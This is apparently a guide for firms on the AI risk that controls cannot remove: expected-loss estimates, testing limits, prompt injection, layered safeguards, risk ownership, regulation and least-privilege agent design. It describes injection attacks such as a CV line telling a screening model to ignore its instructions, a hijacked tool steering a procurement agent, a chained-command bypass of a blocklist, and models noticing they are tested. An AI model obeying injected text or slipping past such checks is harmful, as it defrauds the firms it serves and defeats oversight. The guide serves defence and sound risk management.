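# Managing the AI risk that firms cannot eliminate: access limits, human review, monitoring and incident response

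## Why some AI risk remains and what controls can do about it

Firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, screen job applicants, write software and pay bills, and some of that work goes wrong. A model misreads a document, an employee uses it for something it does badly, or an outsider manipulates it. Good preparation makes these failures rarer and less damaging but does not eliminate them, so a firm that deploys AI has to manage the remaining risk for as long as the system runs.

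*Inherent risk* is the expected harm from a use of AI before the firm applies any controls, and *residual risk* is the expected harm that remains afterwards. A *control* is a measure that prevents a failure, detects it, or limits and repairs its effects.

Two parties can apply controls. The *provider* develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. An insurer that buys a claims assistant from a software company is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. Deployers usually cannot retrain the model as providers can, but they choose what work to give the model and what it can access.

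That choice matters most with *AI agents*, systems that plan and take actions through software tools without a person directing each step. An agent can move money by mistake before anyone steps in, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer can lead to a payment only if a person acts on it.

### Expected loss

A simple formula gives the size of the risk over a period:

expected loss = number of actions × failure rate × mean loss per failure

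In an example with invented figures, a firm's AI agent pays 10,000 invoices a month. Before controls, it pays 1% of them wrongly, and each error costs £400 on average. The inherent risk of this use is therefore an expected loss of 10,000 × 0.01 × £400, or £40,000 a month.

The formula gives an average, so a hundred errors of £400 and a single error of £40,000 produce the same expected loss, though a small firm might survive only the smaller errors. The formula also suits accidents better than attacks. An attacker can try again after a failure and will aim for the largest payment available, so the failure rate and mean loss from ordinary errors are poor guides to losses from attacks. A firm does better to estimate losses from errors and attacks separately and add the results.

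### Why the failure rate stays above zero

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and most products then pick one at random according to those probabilities, so the same invoice submitted twice can get two different answers. Developers can switch off the randomness in some systems to make answers repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a small change in the invoice's layout may still alter it.

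Testing provides limited assurance against rare failures. Suppose the invented firm tests its agent on 300 invoices and finds no errors. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass that test about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05), so the firm cannot confidently rule out a failure rate that would mean 100 wrong payments a month. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean tests, and the test invoices must resemble the real ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, a safety document from September 2026, says that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations.

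Resemblance is the harder condition to meet. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to test its models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, against 13% for human testers. Anyone relying on the human testers would have passed most of those scenarios as safe. Using more test attacks doesn't guarantee wider coverage either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

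Models can also recognise that they are in a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures this effect, a deployer cannot know how much to discount the test results.

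### The NCSC's argument on prompt injection

Random variation and limited testing affect many kinds of software. Language models have the further weakness that they do not separate instructions from data. In *prompt injection*, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in material an AI system reads, and the system follows the text as an instruction.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published the best-known statement of the problem in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, begins with the example of a recruiter. The recruiter's system instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then supplies each candidate's CV as data. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions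 and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. The invented invoice agent is exposed in the same way, since outsiders write every invoice it reads.

David C thinks it is dangerous to see this as a new version of SQL injection, as security engineers tend to do. SQL is a language for querying databases. On a badly built website, a visitor can type a database command into a box meant for a surname, and the database will run it. Programmers can properly fix this flaw with a parameterised query, in which they set the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. This works because the database handles commands and data differently.

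A language model has no such built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark which passages are data, or check for suspicious text before the model receives it. In David C's view, these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. They reduce the odds of a successful attack, and he told buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

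David C preferred to compare the problem to a *confused deputy* attack, in which someone with few privileges induces a more privileged program to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, typically by making the program check whose authority lies behind a request. He called language models "inherently confusable" because no equivalent check inside the model is reliable. The designer of an agent should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Some risk will remain despite every defence, and if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, the task may be a poor use of a language model.

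This was an engineer's judgement, and he hedged it, seeing a "good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. SQL injection, the precedent he cited, had a proper fix, but few websites applied it and a decade of breaches followed. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

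### What later work has changed

Two weeks after the NCSC's post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) likewise said that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current methods of separating instructions from data as "best-effort heuristics", and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that labels and warnings in the text create no hard security boundary. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

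The same month, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) attempted a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. It covers models that convert trusted instructions and untrusted content into the same kind of internal representation, as standard language models do. The best possible classifier, guessing from one such representation whether it came from a trusted source, has an error rate of ½ × (1 − TV) when both sources are equally likely. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of representations are identically distributed to 1 when they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the classifier still errs 5% of the time. They argue that the overlap never vanishes because instructions and documents share most of their vocabulary. Training cannot guarantee separation either, because it covers a finite number of phrasings and an attacker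 can choose from an unlimited number.

The result has three limits. For the deeper layers of a model, the paper assumes the overlap and does not prove it. The step about training shows only that good behaviour on the examples seen does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest, which is true of most systems that learn from examples. Finally, the theorem concerns guarantees, not how often attacks succeed. In the paper's own trial, two small models refused all five attacks.

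Attack success rates have fallen a long way. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 1,804 known attacks, on which Anthropic reported a success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The fifteen-attempt rate was between 24% and 53% for most models from other developers, so a deployer's choice of provider can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on 3.77% of those hidden in outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The lower figure deserves some caution because OpenAI had also trained the model using GPT-Red, which generated those direct attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" again but doesn't give a number.

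Fixed benchmarks overstate a model's security, as Anthropic warns. When Gray Swan trained a stronger automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. A safeguard that inspects incoming material for injected instructions cut this to 12.80%. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real life, where attackers seldom know the details of their target and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That is a fair caveat about the percentage, but even with the safeguard on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

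So the NCSC's conclusion stands, and as attack rates fall, more uses can tolerate the remaining risk. The theorem also helps identify those uses, because it does not cover systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. If ordinary software refuses any payment to an unknown account, a manipulated invoice agent cannot make one. Such a check helps the recruiter less, because the harmful output is a favourable score, which the system must be free to give.

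### Which term each control changes

Controls fall into three kinds according to when they act, and each works on a different part of the formula.

| Kind of control | In the invoice example | Effect on expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive | Software blocks payments to accounts missing from the supplier list | Lowers the failure rate |
| Detective | Staff compare completed payments with purchase orders | None alone; allows the firm to correct the error and stop further ones |
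| Corrective | The firm recovers a wrong payment from the recipient | Lowers the mean loss per failure |

A firm can also prevent failures by giving the agent fewer invoices, so that it takes fewer actions. Whether a control prevents or detects a failure depends on timing. Comparing an invoice with its purchase order prevents a loss if staff do it before payment, but a week later it can only reveal one. In this calculation, detection does not reduce losses unless the firm responds, however good the alarm.

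Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving any one of them halves the expected loss. A deployer has little power over how easily a model confuses data with instructions, but it can decide how many actions the model takes and reduce the loss from a single failure by limiting the model's access to tools and data.

Firms usually combine several controls because one can catch what another misses. If, again with invented figures, two checks each miss one wrong payment in ten and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same payment one time in a hundred, so only one of the 100 wrong payments a month gets through. More generally, the chance that both checks miss a payment is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *given that the first already has*. If both checks miss payments because they use the same outdated supplier list, the second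 will miss whatever the first missed. The second check then adds cost and false reassurance but no protection, and ten wrong payments get through each month.

Anthropic's test results suggest that layers of protection can fail on the same attacks. The company describes two safeguards for its agents, one that inspects incoming material and one that inspects outgoing actions, and reasons that an attack would have to defeat both independently. Its tests with the stronger attacker allow a rough check on a related pair, the model's own resistance and the safeguard on incoming material. With Claude Opus 5 in extended reasoning mode, the safeguard cut the rate of successful attacks from 90.93% to 18.21%, so about a fifth of the attacks that could beat the model also got past the safeguard. With Claude Sonnet 5 in the same mode, the rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%, so about four-fifths got past.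 If the two layers failed independently, those fractions should be about equal. The safeguard may work differently on each model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits a familiar pattern in which the attacks that defeat a resistant model also get past the next layer.

One layer can even weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard against misuse for hacking, which routes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger attacker's test, about 64% of requests went to the older model. Every successful injection came through it, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testing either safeguard alone would have missed the problem. A deployer that wants to multiply its protection therefore has to test its layers together and choose layers that fail for different reasons. For example, a second language model reading the same invoice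 may be fooled by the same text, but a fixed rule about bank accounts avoids this because it does not read the text.

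## Deciding what to deploy and who answers for the remaining risk

Before a firm can choose its layers of protection, it has to list the AI systems it runs and what each can do. It then decides which risks to take, and someone has to answer for them.

### Listing the systems in use

The inventory should list each AI system's purpose, provider, model and version, the data it reads, the tools it can use and the person responsible for it. For an agent, the entry should also say whose credentials it uses. An agent that logs in with an employee's account can do whatever that employee can do, and the firm's records will attribute its actions to that employee.

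The purchasing department's list is not enough for a full inventory, because software suppliers add AI features to products the firm already owns and staff use *shadow AI*, tools that the firm has not approved or does not know about. For example, a salesperson might paste a customer list into a free chatbot that appears in no contract or budget. A firm can look for such tools in network traffic, expense claims and the outside applications that staff have connected to their work accounts. It can also ask staff, who are more likely to answer honestly if the firm promises not to punish them and offers an approved tool for the same job. None of this will find a chatbot on someone's personal phone, so the inventory will have gaps.

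Agents make the inventory harder to maintain because some of them create other agents to handle parts of a task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other agencies, advises developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of approved agents and periodically compare it with the agents actually running. The firm's systems should then refuse access to any agent missing from the register. This rule makes the inventory a preventive control, but only on systems the firm runs.

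### Classifying what each system can do

One system can take both harmless and dangerous actions, so a single rating for the whole system hides the difference. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover both. A firm that had rated the agent as routine maintenance would not have accounted for the second action.

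The agencies recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and its reversibility. Impact and likelihood correspond to the mean loss and the failure rate in the expected loss formula. Reversibility deserves a separate rating because it decides how much a firm gains from discovering an error later. The invented invoice agent might receive these ratings:

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood | Reversibility |
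| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match an invoice to a purchase order | None until someone pays | Moderate | Complete |
| Pay a supplier already on the list | £400 on average | 1% | Usually good, since the supplier can refund the money |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment goes astray | Rare by accident, but attractive to a fraudster | Poor once the fraudster moves the money |
| Delete payment records | Hides other failures | Rare | None without a backup |

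Many firms score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This gives a rare disaster (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5), although the firm might not survive the disaster. Likelihood is also harder to estimate than impact or reversibility, because tests provide little evidence about rare failures and an attacker can make an unlikely action happen on purpose. For the worst actions, it is safer to base the decision on impact and reversibility.

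Rating actions one at a time can still miss dangerous combinations. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can leak the records, even if each ability would be harmless without the other. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so a firm should also classify the combinations that each agent's access makes possible.

### Choosing a response to each risk

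The invented invoice agent's inherent risk of £40,000 a month, or £4 per invoice, is an average. If errors occur independently, most months will have between 80 and 120 of them, costing about £32,000 to £48,000. Errors with a common cause, such as a large supplier's new invoice layout, would make bad months worse than that.

A firm can respond to a risk in four ways, and it can use different ones for different actions of the same agent. It can *avoid* the risk by not giving the agent the task. Changing bank details is a good task to withhold because it is rarely needed and a person can do it. The firm can also *reduce* the risk with controls. The payment errors cost £40,000 a month, so judged by expected loss alone, no set of controls against them is worth more than that, although a firm may sensibly pay extra to rule out a loss that would ruin it.

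It can also *transfer* the risk, by buying insurance or by making the provider liable in the contract. This shifts only the financial loss. The unpaid supplier still blames the firm, and a cap on the provider's liability may leave the firm with most of a large loss. The firm *accepts* whatever risk remains, even if nobody has decided to, because an agent that is already running exposes the firm to that risk.

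### Recording who accepts the remainder

When a firm accepts a risk, a named person should be responsible for it. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, several agents each handle a narrow part of approving payments. When a payment goes wrong, the logs are fragmentary and nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it. Naming an owner doesn't identify the cause, but the firm at least knows who has to deal with the consequences. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that firms often assume a chart of who reports to whom is enough, but "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It asks for evidence such as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and the event that triggers intervention.

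The owner should control the budget that would bear the loss and have the power to stop the system. If the owner is instead the head of security, who understands the risk best, the department that gains from the agent has no reason to limit it, and the owner cannot weigh the gain against the danger. The security team is better placed to advise and to check the figures.

An acceptance of risk also needs conditions and an expiry date, because the facts behind it change. For example, the provider may replace the model, someone may connect a new tool, or the number of invoices may double. The expiry date works only if missing it has an automatic consequence, such as the agent losing its permission to pay until the owner reviews the risk and signs again. Otherwise, the owner can keep postponing the review.

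For the invoice agent, the record might read as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Use | An agent pays supplier invoices, up to 10,000 a month |
| Inherent risk from errors | 10,000 × 1% × £400 = £40,000 a month |
| Risk from attacks | A separate estimate, starting from the most an attacker could take with the agent's access |
| Risks avoided | The agent cannot change bank details or add suppliers |
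| Controls | Each control, with the evidence that it works |
| Risks transferred | Insurance and contract terms, with their exclusions and caps |
| Residual risk | The expected loss after controls, with a limit of £10,000 a month for errors |
| Owner | The finance director, by name, with authority to stop the agent |
| Conditions | The model, tools and volume of invoices stay as they were in testing |
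| Early review | Any successful attack, any broken condition, or more than 130 agent errors in a month |
| Expiry | Six months after signature, when the agent goes back to drafting payments for staff to release |

The finance director cannot sign this yet because expected losses of £40,000 are four times the limit. The controls have to reduce those losses by at least three-quarters. Writing the limit down before calculating the losses matters because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be just above the result.

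### Widening autonomy in stages

A firm can learn a good deal about an agent by watching it do real work before giving it the power to do harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend starting with limited access and independence, then using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them. The invoice agent could first draft every payment for staff to release, then pay small invoices from known suppliers by itself, then larger ones.

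The firm needs to set a criterion for each step in advance. Suppose staff check 3,000 drafts and find 30 errors, a rate of 1%. The true rate probably lies between about 0.7% and 1.4% (a 95% confidence interval). That sample is enough to support the estimate in the acceptance record, and at this firm's volume it takes about nine days to collect. If the criterion were an error rate no higher than 1%, the same sample would not be enough, since the true rate could well be higher.

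A firm learns much less about attacks than about ordinary errors while the agent only drafts payments. Fraudsters have little to gain from an agent that cannot pay anyone, so the absence of successful attacks at this stage may only mean that nobody has tried. The threat changes when the agent gains the right to make payments, so before then the firm needs to test it with deliberate attacks as well as count its ordinary errors.

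The criteria for moving back should be easier to meet than the criteria for moving forward, since a needless retreat wastes some staff time and a late one can do far more harm. The early-review line of 130 errors follows this principle. With 100 errors expected and a standard deviation of about ten, chance alone would push a month's total above 130 only about once in 50 years if errors are independent, so a month with that many errors almost certainly means that something has changed. The agencies also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and having a way to return to an earlier version that worked. The firm also needs staff to return to an earlier stage, because nobody will be there to release 10,000 drafts a month if it has moved its payments clerks to other jobs.

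### Two frameworks for organising the work

A firm with one agent can manage all this with a spreadsheet and a diligent finance director, but a firm with hundreds of AI systems needs a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and checks it uses to run and correct its controls. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems, and an outside auditor can certify that a firm meets them.

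The standard follows a four-stage cycle. In *planning*, the firm sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI risks against them and chooses how to treat each one. It also assesses how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must compare its chosen controls with the 38 reference controls in the standard's annex and justify leaving any out. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. In *operation*, the firm carries out the plan and repeats the assessments at set intervals and after significant changes. *Evaluation* covers measurement, internal audits and reviews by senior management, and *improvement* means correcting failures and their causes.

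These requirements concern the process. The standard sets no limit on wrong payments and no rule on whether an agent may pay invoices at all. The firm also decides which parts of its business the management system covers, so a certificate may apply to one product and not to the agent in the accounts department. Even if it covers the agent, a certificate is weaker evidence than a test of the agent, because it shows only that an auditor found a working process.

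The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published in 2023, covers similar topics but is voluntary and has no certificate. It groups the desired outcomes under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and the inventory of AI systems, and supports the other three. Under *map*, the firm establishes what a system is for, whom it could affect, and how likely and large the effects would be. Under *measure*, the firm tests the system and tracks its risks over time. Under *manage*, it decides whether to go ahead, chooses among the four responses to each important risk, documents the residual risk and makes sure someone can switch the system off.

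NIST says its framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, and it leaves the firm to choose which outcomes to pursue and in what depth. In practice, ISO/IEC 42001 differs because a firm can fail an audit against it. An auditor can ask to see the managers' approval of a residual risk, and if there is none, the firm has to correct the defect. A firm that uses the NIST framework has to check for that approval itself. Neither framework requires an expiry date for each acceptance, so a firm that wants one must add it.

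### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

EU law limits the firm's choice for some systems. Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* names employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and justice among them. The second covers AI in products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system that scores job applicants would normally belong to the first group. The invoice agent appears to belong to neither.

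Providers of high-risk systems have the heavier obligations. The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires them to manage risk throughout the system's life and to bring the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, to a level "judged to be acceptable". They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control what they cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable". Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not a firm's own financial losses, and only those risks that a provider can reasonably address through design or information. If a deployer gives a well-designed system too much access, it creates a risk that the provider may never have assessed.

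Providers must also build systems that people can oversee. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The design must help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much.

Deployers have their own duties once the provider has designed the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor the system in use. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report any serious incident immediately, first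 to the provider.

The provider then reports to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* text shortens this limit to 10 days for a death and two days for the most disruptive incidents. It allows providers to submit an incomplete first report to meet the deadline.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026 the position is as follows:

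| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers of any AI system | In force since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Manage risk and design for oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Oversee, monitor, keep logs and give notice of incidents | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |
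| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until the dates above |

The duty to report incidents, in the last row, is in a part of the Act that the new regulation did not postpone. But it covers high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. The regulation also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read together, these provisions mean that the reporting duty applies to almost nothing today, although this is not explicit in the regulation. The Commission had still not published its final guidance on these reports when the Future of Privacy Forum described the new timetable in the summer.

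The exemption could matter more than the delay. According to a recital, it covers new copies of a type and model already on the market, as long as the design stays the same. An employer that buys an established CV-screening product in 2028 might therefore have none of the deployer's duties. This largely depends on whether replacing the language model inside such a product counts as a significant change. Public authorities have no permanent exemption, and they and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives different dates for existing systems, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026 and a deadline for public authorities of 31 December 2030. Firms should use the dates in the regulation, which is the binding text.

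The AI Act currently requires every deployer to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since July firms have not had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Act also bans certain uses and sets some transparency rules, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. It therefore leaves the firm to decide almost entirely for itself how much risk to accept from the invoice agent.

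### Whether to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The six cyber security agencies tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. CISA (2026), the American civilian agency, announced their joint guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies say that until security practices and standards mature, firms should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Sometimes firms should not use an agent at all, and the agencies suggest looking first at simpler ways to handle a repetitive task, including dropping it.

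The guidance's reasons are mostly about how little a firm can verify. Test results for agents may change with small differences in wording and capture only part of real conditions. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them, and a failure in one component can spread to others. These reasons fit the evidence on testing and prompt injection. However, the guidance supports them with hypothetical cases and gives no figures for how often agents cause harm or how large the losses are, so a firm cannot use it to estimate how much safety it gains by keeping an agent away from a particular task.

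The case for wider use starts with the process the agent would replace. Suppose the clerks who pay the invoices today make errors on 0.5% of them, at the same £400 each. Those errors lose the firm £20,000 a month, so switching to the agent would add £20,000 to its losses rather than the full £40,000, before counting any savings. If controls brought the agent's error rate below the clerks' rate, keeping the clerks would carry a greater risk of ordinary errors. A strict rule may also lead staff who cannot have an approved agent to use an unapproved one without the firm's knowledge.

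Two things weaken this argument. Clerks make scattered mistakes, while an agent can repeat the same mistake across thousands of invoices before anyone notices. Comparing error rates also leaves out attacks. A fraudster who finds wording that deceives one copy of an agent may be able to use it against every firm that runs the same model, but would have to deceive each clerk separately.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "low-risk" means. If it refers to inherent risk, the rule excludes any agent that moves money, however well the firm protects it, whereas a firm can reduce residual risk enough to meet the rule by limiting what the agent can do. The guidance is unclear on this. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks, but it also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and temporary credentials for high-impact ones, which would be unnecessary if nobody gave agents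 such work. The agencies seem to expect many firms to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

Their rule is a sound starting point, and firms should keep to it for longer when actions cannot be reversed. As a permanent limit on whole categories of work, it is too broad, because it treats a £40 payment to a supplier the firm has used for ten years like a £40,000 payment to a new account. Firms also give up fairly little by having the agent only draft payments, since they get much of its help while staff keep the power to pay. A firm that wants to go beyond the rule should be able to show that the payments it hands over are small and recoverable, that the limits on them have withstood attack tests, and that a named person has accepted the remaining risk.

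## Limiting what an AI system can reach and do

To keep an AI agent's payments small and recoverable, a firm needs limits that are enforced outside the agent. A model that misreads an invoice, or follows an instruction hidden in one, may also fail to follow a limit in its own instructions. A limit in the firm's payment system still applies when the model makes these mistakes.

Such limits follow the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a user or system only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. With ordinary software, programmers fix the steps in advance and can work out the permissions from them. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the access it needs depends on the plan it picks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a report from approved records. The agent could process the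 records locally, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, but the task can be done without the extra ones. A firm that sets permissions by watching what an agent uses will therefore tend to grant too much access.

### One payment from request to log

Suppose a supplier sends the invented firm an invoice for £480, and the agent decides to pay it. The request passes through six controls.

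The agent first proves its *identity*. It has its own account and cryptographic key, so the payment system can apply rules written for this agent and attribute the payment to it. If three agents share a key, the firm cannot tell which of them made a payment or cut off one without stopping all three. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn that attackers can steal keys that firms share between agents, protect poorly or never change. A thief with such a key can act under a trusted identity, and software that looks for unusual behaviour may not detect this.

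The agent then receives a *short-lived credential*, a digital pass that lets it pay this invoice and expires after, say, five minutes. Anyone who copies the pass can use it only for that invoice and only until it expires, whereas a permanent password would give them access to the account until somebody changed it. In some designs that Zhou and Zhang survey, the agent never holds the credential, so it can't give it away if it is manipulated. A separate program keeps the credential, checks that the request matches what the user approved, and carries out the operation.

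Ordinary software outside the model then runs a *policy check*. It confirms that this agent may make payments, that the supplier and bank account are on the firm's list, and that the amount matches the purchase order.

Permissions have to be checked on every request. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a firm adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that handles customer support, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on saved "allow" decisions, the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

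A policy check can also fail because the credential it checks omits the user's restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service verifies the credential correctly but would deliver any message to anyone. The invoice agent's credential should therefore name the supplier, invoice and amount. The checking software must also interpret the request correctly. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a flaw reported in March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the agent chained several commands together, the software compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands.

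The fourth control is an *allowed list of tools*. The invoice agent can read invoices, look up purchase orders and suppliers, and request payments. It has no web browser, email or command line, so it cannot follow an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger.

A *spending or rate cap* then limits how much the agent can pay and how quickly. Caps are easy to get wrong when agents work in parallel. If a firm runs two copies of the agent, each with a £5,000 daily limit, together they can spend £10,000 a day. Zhou and Zhang propose a single shared limit from which each agent reserves an amount before paying. The system must check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim the same last £480.

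Retries can also defeat a cap. If the bank's reply never arrives, the payment may still have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. Banks and other services can recognise a repeat if both attempts carry the same reference. But an agent may change its request when it retries, perhaps by splitting the payment in two. The payment software, not the agent, should therefore create the reference from the supplier and invoice number. Until the bank confirms what happened, the £480 should count as spent.

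Finally, the payment system records the request and the result of each check in a *log the agent cannot write to*. The agencies' patching agent deleted the firewall logs, which it could not have done under this arrangement.

### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

All six controls can work as designed while the agent acts for the wrong person, a problem known as the confused deputy. The agencies illustrate this with a procurement agent. A firm gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every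 action under its own identity.

The system did not check whether the party behind each request was authorized to make it. Stronger identity checks alone would not have helped much, because the requests to the financial systems did come from the procurement agent. A scheduling tool should not be able to approve payments, so a payment approval request that originates there should fail even when a powerful agent passes it on.

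Narrower access would also have reduced the damage. The firm granted the permissions once, for convenience, and nothing prompted it to review them. Permissions need an automatic expiry date for the same reason that risk acceptances do. The agencies also say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

### Letting privileges fall to the level of the source

David C passes on a rule from an exchange on X between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If it reads material from several parties, it should have only the privileges of the least trusted one. Under this rule, an agent that has read an email from a stranger may do only what the firm would let that stranger do.

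This rule directly addresses the confused deputy problem, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can do nothing through it that they could not already do themselves. But the rule is strict. A supplier may send the firm an invoice but may not pay itself from the firm's account, so an agent that has read the invoice may not pay it either. A firm that applies the rule literally can still automate invoice payments, but only by splitting the work between one part that reads invoices and has no power to pay, and another that makes payments without reading the invoices.

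### Two designs that separate reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to make this split. All six are meant to make it impossible for untrusted text that a model has read to trigger a harmful action.

In one example, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. In a naive design, instructions in a malicious file could make the agent collect other files and send them to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The main agent sees only these answers, not the text of the files. An attacker can still get a malicious file classed as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing a fake invoice.

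The invented firm could adapt this by having an isolated model fill in a form with the supplier number, purchase order number and amount. Ordinary software would reject anything that did not fit the form, compare the entries with the purchase order, and take the bank account from the supplier list. At worst, a hostile invoice could cause the model to enter wrong numbers on the form.

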